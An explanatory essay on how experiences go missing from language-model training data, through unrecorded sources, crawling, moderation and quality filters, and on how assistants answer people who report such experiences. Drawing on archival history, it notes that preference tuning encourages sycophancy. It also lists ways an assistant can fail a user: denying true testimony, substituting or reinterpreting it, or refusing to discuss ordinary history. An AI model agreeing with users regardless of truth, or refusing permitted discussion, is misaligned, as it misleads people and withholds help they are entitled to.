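# Whose experiences are missing from AI training data, and what happens when people report them to a language model

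## What does it mean for an experience to be missing from training data?

An experience is missing from a language model's training data when the text the model learned from contains no account of it, or accounts so few or so one-sided that the model has almost nothing to go on. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from text people have written, most of it gathered from the web, so they have a lot to draw on for subjects many people wrote about and little for others.

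People often confuse two questions: whose lives, which practices and which periods left usable text behind, and how a model responds when someone tells it about something missing from its data. Researchers can study the first by inspecting collections of text, but for the second they have to look at the model's answers.

### How a language model is built

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work on a large language model into data acquisition, pretraining, finetuning, preference tuning and inference, which is the everyday use of the finished model.

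Developers begin by assembling a pretraining corpus, the large collection of text from which the model first learns. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that Dolma, a corpus published in full, contains three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.3% of them from Common Crawl. The rest of such corpora commonly comes from code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Newer corpora are larger. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, sets a target of about 20 trillion tokens for the first phase of training alone. Before training, developers filter the text with rules or classifiers that remove pages judged duplicate, low in quality or toxic.

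In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men". The training program then computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, which is higher when that probability was lower. It adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. No step labels sentences as true or false. Repeated over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that reproduces common patterns in its corpus readily and rare ones seldom.

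The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on human preferences. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to predict these rankings. They then adjust the language model's parameters so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. Barolo notes that, as a side effect, this procedure rewards agreeable answers and so encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

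Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024, so at release its training data was missing more than ten months of events.

The public uses models with other software built around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists web access among the common additions, along with filters that block harmful messages or answers while the system is in use. A separate model that does this blocking is called a guardrail. Web search fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input while it writes an answer, but doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining.

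### Six ways to be absent

In an invented case, a midwife worked in a hill village in the 1950s. She left the cord uncut until the afterbirth had come, and when a baby was slow to breathe, she laid the afterbirth in a basin of warm water, with the cord still attached, and waited. Every woman in the village knew about the basin. One of them, who carried the water when she was twelve, is now in her eighties and describes the practice to a chat assistant.

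Perhaps nobody recorded the experience. The midwife kept no notes, and the parish register gave the child's name and the date but didn't describe the birth. The historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot identified four moments when silences enter history, and the first is the making of sources. Better web crawling or filtering can't recover an unrecorded experience, and the old woman's message to the assistant may be the first written account of the basin.

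Suppose instead that a district nurse described the basin in a notebook that is now in a box in the county archive. A historian can visit the archive and read it, but a web crawler cannot. The same is true of a folklorist's tape that nobody has transcribed.

The archive may also have put the notebook online without the crawler ever collecting it. The page may sit behind a login, the crawler may not have reached that part of the site, or the page may have disappeared first. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, describe how campaigns of false reporting lead social media platforms to remove a disproportionate share of health information by and for transgender people. A crawler that visits after the removal can't collect that information. Pages published after the knowledge cutoff are also missing.

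A filter can still discard a page after it has been collected. FineWeb-Edu, one of the sources for LLM-jp-4, keeps only Common Crawl documents that score high for educational value. Developers have a good reason for this, since the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* cites evidence that training on FineWeb-Edu substantially improves performance in science and mathematics. But a granddaughter's rambling blog post about the basin would probably score low, and its anatomical words might trigger a rule against sexual content. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which tools for detecting toxic language wrongly flagged text from historically marginalised groups more often than other text. Audits of corpus filters have looked for similar losses. Some teams, however, use filtering to improve the balance of topics and sources.

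If the blog post survives, it is still rare. A page of 2,000 tokens makes up one ten-billionth of a corpus of 20 trillion. Accounts of hospital births from the same decade run to many thousands of pages, so the model's predictions favor hospital births. A setting called temperature, which affects how a system picks its words, can increase this bias. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives 90% to the hospital version of the next word and 10% to the village version, the squares are 0.81 and 0.01, and the village version drops to about 1.2%. A system that always picks the most likely word never produces the village version. Weidinger and colleagues suspected that always picking the most likely word helps to entrench the most probable view of a subject.

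The last possibility is that the corpus describes the basin only in the words of outsiders. A health inspector visited in 1958 and wrote of an untrained woman with insanitary habits. Three later histories of rural medicine quote the inspector but no mothers. An audit that counts mentions of places or topics would show the practice as fairly well covered, and would miss that the corpus has no account by the people who lived it.

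Web search can make up for a page that the crawler skipped, a filter removed or the model barely retained, if someone thinks to search and the search engine ranks the page high enough to be found. It can't retrieve the notebook in the box. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can tell which of the six absences applies because, as Barolo reports, companies usually disclose a cutoff date or a token count but keep the detailed composition of the corpus private.

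### Ways to fail the person who reports it

The old woman's message is a first-person report, a statement about something she did, saw or lived through. Assume that it is true. An assistant can fail her in at least five ways:

1. Flat denial. The answer states that midwives of the period did no such thing.
2. Suggesting that she was misled. The answer proposes that she has fallen for a folk tale, or that her memory has deceived her.
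3. Substituting a more familiar story. She asks about the basin and receives a paragraph on hot water and clean towels, as though that were what she had described.
4. Reinterpreting the experience. The answer accepts that there was a basin, and explains that it must really have been for washing the child.
5. Refusing to discuss it. The assistant declines to talk about unsafe birth practices, or a guardrail blocks the message before the main model produces anything.

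A denial is an answer that says or implies that a true event or experience did not occur. Flat denials and suggestions of false memory both qualify. Substitution and reinterpretation deny by implication, and are harder to spot because the tone can be warm. For example, Weidinger and colleagues describe a model that defines a family as a married man and woman with their own children, which implies that other families don't exist without contradicting anyone in particular. Refusal makes no claim about the past, but its harm builds up across many conversations. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a system that fails to complete "the Holocaust was" but completes a sentence about the Cultural Revolution would contribute to the erasure of shared knowledge.

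An assistant still doesn't have to believe everything it is told. The old woman's message may contain two claims, that the midwife used the basin and that the basin revived babies. The second is about physiology, so an assistant can question it on medical evidence without doubting what she saw.

Doubting that an event happened also requires a reason, and its absence from the training data is often a weak one. Suppose the chance of finding no trace of the basin is 99% if the midwife used it and 100% if she did not. Someone who began at even odds and found nothing should lower their estimate that she used it from 50% to 49.7%. Now suppose the claim is that a large country's parliament burned down in 2019. If it had, the chance of finding no trace would be perhaps one in a thousand, so finding none should lower the estimate from 50% to 0.1%, which justifies doubt. A model's evidence is weaker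 still, because it cannot search its training data and can at best fail to recall something. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) uses the philosopher Martin Miragoli's term "epistemic conformism" for treating only statistically dominant information as relevant, merely because it is dominant. Doing so ignores the difference between these two cases.

"I don't know of this practice" is not a denial either. Researchers call this answer abstention, which means the model says it does not know instead of guessing. The answer describes only the limits of the model. "There is no record of this practice" may sound equally modest, but it is a claim about every archive in the world, including the nurse's notebook.

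### Why a gap does not prove a denial

A model can discuss the basin on the old woman's terms, rather than deny it, even if the practice was missing from its training data, because her description becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. Preference training also pushes models towards agreement. An assistant might respond just as warmly to a story that somebody made up that morning, so a warm response isn't evidence that the model learned about the practice in training.

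A chatbot can also deny an event that is well documented. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, an older kind of system, denied the Holocaust, one of the most heavily documented events in history.

There is still some reason to suspect a connection. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3 (2020) frequently gave common but false answers in place of less common correct ones, so rarity led to errors in at least one early model. But that finding is about how the model answers questions, and a person who reports her own experience has already given it the rarer answer.

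### Two kinds of injustice

In "Testimonial Injustice", the opening chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in Alabama in 1935, is on trial, accused of raping a white girl. The defence shows that whoever beat the girl led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, prejudice prevents the jurors from believing Robinson, rather than leading them to convict a man they privately think is innocent.

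The second kind, hermeneutical injustice, arises before anyone judges whether to believe the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the book's definition: people suffer it when a prejudice built into their society's shared concepts keeps an important part of their lives from being generally understood. Carmita Wood left a university job in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, and Wood gave "personal reasons" on her unemployment insurance form. The office turned her down. No single hearer has to be at fault in such a case, because society lacks the concept needed to understand the experience.

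*Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) objects that Fricker treats the dominant group's concepts as though everyone shared them. A marginalised group may understand its own experience perfectly well and still go unheard because the dominant group ignores the terms used to explain it. The objection applies to the midwife's village, where the women had words for the basin and knew what it was for. Only the inspector's report reached the corpus, and it included neither the words nor the purpose.

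It is less clear whether a model's denial amounts to testimonial injustice, because Fricker excludes innocent error. In one of the chapter's examples, a philosopher looks up an acquaintance online, mistakes him for a medic when he is an ethicist, and so discounts his opinion on a point of ethics. Her mistake does not wrong him as a knower. A model makes a similar mistake if it rejects the basin because nearly every account it learned from describes a hospital, provided it would reject the story from anyone. If it gave the same story less credit when the teller wrote in dialect, the lost credibility would depend on the teller's identity, and Fricker's definition would begin to fit.

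It would fit only in part, because a program may not be able to hold a prejudice. Mollema leaves open whether psychological terms apply to AI at all, but reports an argument that doesn't depend on the answer. According to this argument, people see an algorithm's output as objective, so when it contradicts a person, they believe the person less. On that account, the old woman loses credibility with her grandchildren, who have read the assistant's reply.

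## What have historians learned about gaps in archives?

Historians use the term "archival silence", which the Society of American Archivists defines as a gap in the historical record caused by absent or distorted documentation, whether or not anyone intended it. Because the definition includes distortion, the health inspector's report on the midwife is part of the silence about her, even though it mentions her.

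### Four moments

Most current writing on gaps in archives traces back to *Silencing the Past* (Trouillot, 1995), a Haitian anthropologist and historian's book on how power shapes what people later accept as history. It locates silence at four moments: when someone makes a source, such as a letter or an entry in a register; when someone gathers sources into an archive; when someone retrieves facts from the archive and makes a narrative of them; and when people later decide which narratives matter, a judgement Trouillot calls retrospective significance.

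In practice the moments overlap. A clerk who thinks an event trivial doesn't write it down, and a historian who finds no record of it may decide it was trivial. Trouillot offers the four moments as tools for thinking about silences, which differ in kind and so need different remedies. For example, one chapter of his book recovers the story of Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution who had once been a slave. The sources on him were poor but sufficient, and Trouillot only had to rearrange them. He had no new facts to offer about the revolution as a whole, where the problem was what people had done with the facts they had.

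### A revolution that people refused to believe

In August 1791, enslaved people rose in the north of Saint-Domingue, France's most valuable colony. After thirteen years of war, they and their allies defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti. In his chapter *An Unthinkable History*, Trouillot argues that the revolution was "unthinkable even as it happened". In 1790, a colonist named La Barre wrote to his wife in France that a revolt was impossible and that the whites slept with their doors and windows open.

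When news of the slave rebellion reached France, most people with an interest in the colony thought it must be false. On 30 October 1791 Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of an antislavery society called the Friends of the Blacks, told the French Assembly why. He argued that nobody could bring fifty thousand slaves together so fast, that slaves could not conceive of a rebellion by themselves, and that no white or mixed-race colonist would be mad enough to incite them to one. Even if they had risen, he said, the French troops would have beaten them.

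Brissot had the news but mistakenly rejected it because it contradicted what he thought he knew about enslaved people. So in people, as in chatbots, a gap in the record and the denial of a true report can each occur without the other.

Once the news was confirmed, observers accepted that there was a rebellion but looked for outsiders behind it, whether royalists, the British, free people of colour or French republicans. When a deputy named Blangilly suggested that the slaves might simply want to be free, Trouillot reports, most of his colleagues rejected the idea. In 1802 General Leclerc, whom France had sent to retake the colony, predicted that the war would be over in two weeks. It went on for about two years. Like the observers who looked for hidden instigators, an assistant might accept the old woman's report that there was a basin but then explain that it was really for something else.

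According to Trouillot, later historians repeated both responses. General works tended towards what he calls erasure. The *Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, which covers 1789 to 1945, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue. Specialists could hardly leave the revolution out, but they tended towards banalization, explaining each act of resistance separately. In their accounts, one slave ran away because she was hungry and another because her master beat her, so there seemed to be no general resistance to explain. In one of their earliest negotiations with the French, the rebels asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and for an end to the whip. Trouillot writes that most historians of the revolution knew of these demands but did not discuss them.

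Many histories neglect the Haitian Revolution, even though France lost more men in Saint-Domingue than at Waterloo and its officials left extensive records. The neglect also crosses political lines. The Penguin dictionary and the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm's book on the age of revolutions both gave the revolution little or no space, and Trouillot doubts that Hobsbawm and the dictionary's editors had much else in common. He concludes that "effective silencing does not require a conspiracy."

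The word "unthinkable" may be too strong. By Trouillot's own account, the planters' spokesmen took the news seriously at once, colonial law punished resistance severely, and a French novel of 1771 had already imagined a black avenger of the New World. He answers that planters had prepared for individual acts or a sudden riot, that the writers were giving warnings rather than predictions, and that nobody had drawn up a plan against a general insurrection. His reply is fair, though he concedes in it that some people could imagine a good deal. It is safer to claim that many well-informed people in Paris dismissed an accurate report because of who it was about, and Brissot's speech is direct evidence of that.

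Gaps also arose when the sources were created. Most of the rebels could not read or write, and they wrote down few of their aims before acting on them. Historians therefore depend heavily on what the rebels' opponents wrote.

### People known only from other people's records

That dependence is much worse for enslaved women. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) starts from a name in a trial transcript. In June 1792 an English court tried Captain John Kimber for the murder of two girls aboard the slave ship *Recovery*. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one of them over several days. Kimber's counsel asked whether another girl, named Venus, had been in the same state. The surgeon said there was a girl of that name, but he didn't know that she was in the same state. The jury acquitted Kimber on both charges, and nobody at the trial reported anything Venus had said.

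According to Hartman, no autobiographical narrative survives by any woman who was taken captive through the Middle Passage, the crossing from Africa to the Americas. Yet women like Venus appear throughout the records of Atlantic slavery, in ledgers, overseers' journals and medical treatises written by the people who owned, sold or abused them. A reader could go through all of these mentions without learning what any of the women thought.

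Hartman responds to these gaps with a method she calls critical fabulation. She rearranges the elements of the archival story, tells it from contested points of view and imagines what might have happened, while making clear that she is imagining. But she decided against one scene she had wanted to write, in which the two girls were friends and one held the other as she died. In the essay she sketches the scene, admits that she wanted it partly to console herself, and gives it up, leaving the girls as she found them in the archive. A language model would write the same scene in seconds for anyone who asked, which is one reason to be careful about using models to fill archival gaps.

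Marisa Fuentes uses similar material on eighteenth-century Bridgetown, Barbados, in *Dispossessed Lives* (2016). One chapter begins with a newspaper notice for a runaway named Jane, which describes her scars and brand so that strangers can recognise her. Fuentes reads the description as evidence of what people had done to Jane, and reconstructs the town she would have had to move through. The notice was meant to recover property, but it also preserved facts about violence that the owner had no interest in reporting.

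Some enslaved people did get their words into the record, under terrible conditions. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022), who study Dutch colonial archives, cite the historian Marjoleine Kars, who wrote a history of the slave revolt that began in the Dutch colony of Berbice in 1763. She used 900 testimonies that officials took from enslaved people after suppressing the revolt. The witnesses had strong reason to tell their interrogators whatever would keep them alive, but Kars argues that the testimonies still contain information about what these people went through.

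### What spoken testimony can establish

Where there are no written records, historians can sometimes learn about the past by asking people. Jan Vansina, who worked on Central Africa, argued from the early 1960s that historians could use oral traditions, accounts passed down through generations, as evidence if they found out who had passed an account on and what those people stood to gain from it. He acknowledged that each retelling can reshape a story to suit the present, and that traditions are poor evidence for dates. Communities often know a lot about the last few generations and about their own origins, but very little about the time between, which Vansina called the floating gap.

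In 1949, police in the Italian steel town of Terni killed a young worker named Luigi Trastulli during a protest against Italy's entry into NATO. Decades later, Alessandro Portelli interviewed townspeople who had lived through that period, and many of them placed the death in 1953, during street fights over mass layoffs at the steelworks. Written records show that they were wrong, but Portelli thought the error was worth studying because it revealed what the death had come to mean to them. They had moved it to the struggle that mattered most to them.

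The old woman who carried the midwife's water is a witness in Portelli's sense. Her granddaughter, retelling the story in forty years, would be passing on a tradition in Vansina's sense. Even if the old woman gets the year of a birth wrong, her account is still good evidence that the midwife used the basin and of what the village believed it did.

### Indexes, scanning and search

A document can survive and reach an archive but still be effectively lost if it isn't listed in the catalogues and indexes, called finding aids, that historians use to search the collection.

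The Dutch National Archives holds about 10,000 wills, filling 53,370 pages, of people who served the Dutch East India Company in Asia. Luthra and colleagues report that when archivists compiled an index of names in the nineteenth century, they listed only the European men who had made the wills. They left out the wives, though many couples made a will together, and everyone whom the wills merely mention. In one will, a Company bookkeeper frees two slaves, Poedak of Mangerijen and Bermoela of Bali, on condition that they first join the Reformed Church. A descendant who looked for Bermoela in the index would not find the name, although it appears in the will. Luthra and colleagues have made 68,429 annotations in the wills. Programmers can use these to train software to find the people the index omits, including some whom the wills never name.

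Old cataloguing decisions still affect what a computer search finds. Karin Wulf, writing for the American Historical Association (2024), describes a search for "woman" or "women" in the catalogue of the John Carter Brown Library in Rhode Island. The top result is William Godwin's memoir of his wife, Mary Wollstonecraft, and her own *Vindication of the Rights of Woman* comes fifth. The catalogue has a subject category for women authors, but the cataloguers put neither Wollstonecraft nor the Mexican poet Sor Juana Inés de la Cruz in it.

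Scanning is expensive, and institutions tend to begin with what they already value. The Massachusetts Historical Society holds millions of items. It has provided separate digital access and a dedicated search tool for the papers of President John Adams and his family, which number a little over 100,000. In Britain, the National Archives held more than 160,000 letters seized from captured ships between 1652 and 1815, and most remained unopened until the Prize Papers Project began to examine them.

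Choices about what to digitize affect what historians write. Ian Milligan found that doctoral students of Canadian history cited two Toronto newspapers far more often once they could search them online, with no comparable rise for newspapers that lacked such databases. The students could still have read the other newspapers on microfilm, but a web crawler can collect only text that is online.

### Training corpora as informal archives

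Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru applied this thinking to machine learning in *Lessons from Archives* (2019). They describe data collection in the field as usually laissez-faire, meaning that developers take what they can easily get. Archivists intervene more, deciding in advance what a collection is for and using set procedures to review what goes into it. The paper draws lessons from archives on consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy.

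*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) uses WebText, the corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, as one of its examples. To select for quality, OpenAI's researchers took web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit if the link had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. The rule was cheap and required no staff to read the pages, but it let the users of one website decide what was worth including.

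Desai and colleagues go further than Jo and Gebru and treat such corpora as informal archives. Archivists use the word appraisal for judging whether a document is worth keeping, and on this view a developer's filter performs appraisal too. One popular filter scores a page by its similarity to text that other researchers have deemed good, such as Wikipedia. This looks like a technical measurement, but someone has decided that encyclopaedic prose is the standard, and the standard works against people who write in other ways. (How much these filters remove, and whose text, is a matter for measurement.)

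Archivists and AI developers also handle offensive material differently. Archivists find plenty of it in colonial records, and Desai and colleagues describe how they consult experts and members of the groups concerned, then mark or annotate the offensive passages and explain their context. The developers of C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, discarded every page that contained any word on a list of bad words. They had a practical reason, since nobody can annotate a web crawl by hand. But annotation lets readers see that something is wrong with a colonial record, and this is impossible once a page has been discarded.

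Corpora also resemble archives in how people keep and reuse them. Developers have copied C4, which comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, so many times that its text is unlikely to disappear, and a page its owner has since deleted may survive only in such a copy. Developers also reuse selections of text made for other models. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus for a model that compared sentences, then Google used it for its language model BERT, and other developers followed. BookCorpus's creators have stopped distributing it, but copies still circulate.

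Trouillot's four moments fit the building of a model roughly as follows.

| Moment | Stage in building a model | How the basin could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | People write, record or post, before any developer is involved | Nobody in the village writes it down |
| Assembling archives | Crawling and filtering | The crawler misses the blog post, or a filter removes it |
| Retrieving facts | Pretraining, web search and the writing of an answer | The model reproduces the common account of hospital births |
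| Judging significance | Preference training, test design and guardrails | Raters prefer the account they already know |

The rows on sources and archives fit well. Trouillot had told the story of the revolution in his first book, before *Silencing the Past*. According to the history website Age of Revolutions (2022), that book was published in Haitian Creole in Brooklyn in 1977, while he was in exile from the Duvalier dictatorship. WebText is an English corpus, so it would not have included the book even if the text had been online. The row on retrieval fits less well, because a historian chooses a fact for a reason and can be asked to explain the choice. The stages also overlap, as Trouillot's moments do. People post models' answers online and crawlers collect them, so answers that raters preferred one year become source material the next.

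Some archivists think the comparison has so far left out provenance, the principle on which their own work rests. It means that archivists keep one creator's records together, in the order the creator gave them, and do not mix them with anyone else's. A letter is easier to understand beside the letter it answers. In recent decades archivists have widened the idea to include the circumstances in which people made and kept a record. For example, a fur trader in Canada wrote a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes the trader and his company, but also the Aboriginal practice of writing on bark, his marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal, and the editors who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

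Developers mostly use the word more narrowly, to mean which dataset a text came from and who owns the rights. That information is useful, particularly in a lawsuit, but it would not help with the midwife. A corpus could include a perfect licence record for the inspector's report without recording that he had come to judge her, or that the women of the village would have described her differently. A standard form doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know the circumstances and interpret them.

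### Where the comparison breaks down

Desai and colleagues accept that corpora are not archives in the traditional sense. Most have little or no information about context and almost nothing that serves as a finding aid. But anyone can search ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages, and a tool called WIMBD measures what several open corpora contain. OpenAI never released WebText and published only a list of its most common web domains. No one can read trillions of tokens, so even the makers of a corpus that large know it through samples and counts.

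Archivists and developers also have different purposes. Archivists keep documents so that people can consult them later, while developers choose text that improves a model's results. A developer who drops a collection of village memoirs because it doesn't help has done the job as defined, so critics can't simply assume that developers have a duty to remember. A better argument is that people now ask these models about history, and the answers can mislead them whatever the training data was meant for.

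The most important difference between an archive and a training corpus is how much one document can change. A few scattered sources were enough for Trouillot to restore Colonel Sans Souci to the history of the Haitian Revolution, and the district nurse's notebook might do the same for the midwife, because a historian can decide that one good witness outweighs many textbooks. Pretraining includes no such decision, so the notebook would have little influence compared with everything else written about childbirth. Adding it to the corpus may change nothing that a user would notice, unless a search retrieves it or the user gives it to the model.

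Trouillot's claim that different silences need different remedies still holds, since it requires only that text can be lost at several stages. Loosening a filter does not help a village that wrote nothing, and a larger crawl is not enough if raters then mark down unfamiliar answers. His point that silences can arise without a conspiracy also holds, because people who compile a bad-words list may want only to keep out pornography and still remove a midwife's writing about anatomy. The warning from Hartman and Fuentes also applies to anyone who audits a corpus by counting mentions.

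Archivists have learned that communities sometimes withhold their records on purpose, which developers could easily overlook. People also delete old posts because they no longer want strangers to read them. The women of the midwife's village may have had good reasons to keep quiet in front of the inspector, and a developer who noticed the gap could not tell from the data alone whether the women would want it filled.

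## How do experiences drop out before training begins?

An account that someone posts online must pass several rounds of selection before a language model can learn from it, and the people who make the earliest selections are usually not thinking about language models. In an invented example, a woman writes on her neighbourhood's social network that a man on her street shouted at her son. She repeats what he shouted, including a racial slur, so that the neighbours will understand why the boy now refuses to walk to school. A month later she publishes a longer version on her blog and adds, in Spanish, what her mother said about it.

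### Moderation on the platform

Platforms find posts to remove through user reports and software. On Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, local volunteers vote on whether a reported or automatically detected post breaks the guidelines, and the author can appeal a removal. Nextdoor's *Terms of Service Report* adds that reports of discrimination go straight to the company's staff. Larger platforms rely more on software. Facebook said its models removed 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, 97% of them before any user had flagged them, according to Stanford's institute for artificial intelligence (HAI).

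Such software learns which words and phrases are common in posts that people have labelled toxic and in those labelled acceptable. It then scores every new post, and the platform removes posts above some threshold or sends them to a reviewer. The woman's post contains the same slur as the shout it describes. If few of the labelled examples were complaints about racism, the software has had little chance to learn to tell a complaint from the abuse it quotes.

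Labellers also pass on their own biases. In research that Fortune (2019) described, a program trained on labelled tweets came to associate common African-American phrases with offensiveness, as the labellers had. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, also labelled tweets in African-American English as toxic.

Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied posts very like the woman's. They ran real posts from a neighbourhood-based platform through five widely used moderation algorithms, including what were then the newest language models. All five algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the targets of racism, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely witnessed this kind of suppression thought worse of the community and of their own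 place in it. Some of them might then keep their own stories to themselves, though this is only a guess.

Lee and colleagues also tried rewording the guidelines that tell users what to report. With the new wording, people across the political spectrum were less likely to flag these posts. This may be because many people who flag them think they are following the rules, and stop once the rules make clear that they don't have to. Software already trained on the old labels would need a further fix, such as new examples.

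Whether a flagged post is removed depends on the platform. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that two of its researchers, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, gave identical hate speech to seven moderation systems, and some flagged material that others accepted. The disagreements were larger for some demographic groups than for others. Posts about subjects other than racism are also at risk. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* (Gomes and Sultan, 2024) describes how platforms remove posts that help drug users avoid harm, and cites research suggesting that strict rules on self-harm may also suppress helpful discussion of mental health.

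The people who lose posts in this way do not necessarily want less moderation. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When judging the same comments, women asked for removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%), and Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents asked for it more often than white respondents.

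Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these respondents and measured how much the teams' removals would reduce the toxicity that each group perceived. In four realistic mixes of moderators, including one that matched the US population, Black users gained least of any racial group. The removals eliminated only 10.6% to 13.5% of the toxicity they perceived. The simulations do not describe any actual platform, but together with Lee and colleagues' findings they raise the possibility that moderation takes down a Black user's account of racism while leaving much of the racism up.

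### Closed platforms, crawlers and blocked pages

If the woman's network shows posts only to members, a public crawler could not have collected her post even if nobody had flagged it. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that platforms and neighbours suppress posts like hers, but weaker evidence that training data would otherwise have contained them. A crawler is more likely to collect her blog, which is open to anyone.

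The chance that Common Crawl will collect a given web page is still not high. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed the director and the main engineer of Common Crawl, which then had three employees. In August 2023 its database held about 25 billion web addresses. Each monthly crawl fetched three to five billion of them, about half of which it had fetched before. The engineer said people often claim the archive holds the entire web, but "it's very, very small".

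Common Crawl chooses among addresses by giving each web domain a score called harmonic centrality. Every other domain that leads to it through links adds to the score, and those with shorter routes add more. A domain that links directly adds 1, one whose shortest route takes two steps adds 1/2, one at three steps adds 1/3, and so on. If the only link to the woman's blog comes from a friend's site that nobody links to, the blog scores 1. A newspaper with direct links from 10,000 domains and two-step routes from another million scores at least 510,000.

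The score affects both whether the crawler visits a domain and how many of its pages it collects. Common Crawl also adjusts the ranking in favour of pages it has not fetched recently, which gives obscure pages some chance of being included. But Baack concludes that the method makes sites connected with digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. This conclusion is based on how the score works rather than on a count of missing sites.

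Common Crawl adopted this method because of spam. A crawler that follows every link can get stuck in a network of junk sites, and the director described a crawl in which 80% of the pages were "trying to sell you blenders and stuff". He thought a crawl ten times as large would contain proportionally more junk. That is probably right, but a page may also have no links to it because its author knows few people with websites, and a measure of links cannot distinguish that page from a worthless one.

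Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay out with a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers and the parts of the site they should not enter. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies from that year in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 9.5% fully blocked Common Crawl and 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

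News publishers block AI crawlers more than most websites do. Of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. The share was 55.4% among outlets that a media-rating service judged highly factual and 3.7% among those it judged least factual. Newspapers interview people who would never start a blog, so when newspapers block crawlers, training data also loses testimony that may exist nowhere else online. In FineWeb, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% in the first 2020 release to 0.26% in the first 2025 release.

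However, the same study found no general decline in FineWeb's educational quality. A page missing from Common Crawl may also still be in some models' training data. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for example, have licensing agreements and admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse others.

Blocking protects a publisher's control over its work, which matters, but the person who had the experience seldom decides whether to block. Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, whatever its users would prefer. The woman with the blog may not know that her site could have a robots.txt file.

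### Language detection and quality filters

Suppose the crawler does collect the blog. A developer building an English corpus next runs a program that estimates, from a page's words and letter patterns, how likely it is to be in English. The developer then discards pages that score below a cut-off. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports cut-offs as low as 0.50 and, for the corpus C4, as high as 0.99. These programs assume that each page is in one language, so the grandmother's Spanish could lower the score of a page that is otherwise in English. Lucy and colleagues found that such filters can also remove English pages from regions where English is not the main language.

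Developers then filter pages for quality, commonly with simple rules or a classifier. The 19 rules that Google's DeepMind laboratory devised for its Gopher model, for example, remove pages that are too short or too long, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or use too few common English words. A classifier learns by comparing approved text, such as Wikipedia, with ordinary web pages, then scores each page by its similarity to the approved text. The developer keeps high-scoring pages or samples them more often.

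Lucy and colleagues used websites' "about me" and "about us" pages to find out whose pages these filters remove. They collected these pages from 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, and used software to extract what the owners did and where they were. They paired each with another page from the same site and ran the second page through ten quality and language filters. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, so text by people writing as themselves was already the smaller part before filtering.

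The Gopher rules removed 42% of the pages by people who called themselves jewellery designers and 38% of those by illustrators, but only 16% of those by counsellors. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Lucy and colleagues also found that some of the classifiers in effect filtered by subject matter, so people in some occupations lost more pages because of what they write about. Among pages with low English scores, they found many product lists from sites whose original content had probably been pictures. These filters did not penalise first-person writing as such, since counsellors, who often write about people's lives, did well.

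*AboutMe* remains the most direct evidence about authors because it relies on what people said about themselves. However, it did not examine race or gender, which few people state on "about" pages, and it could cover only sites that Common Crawl had already collected and that had passed an initial language check.

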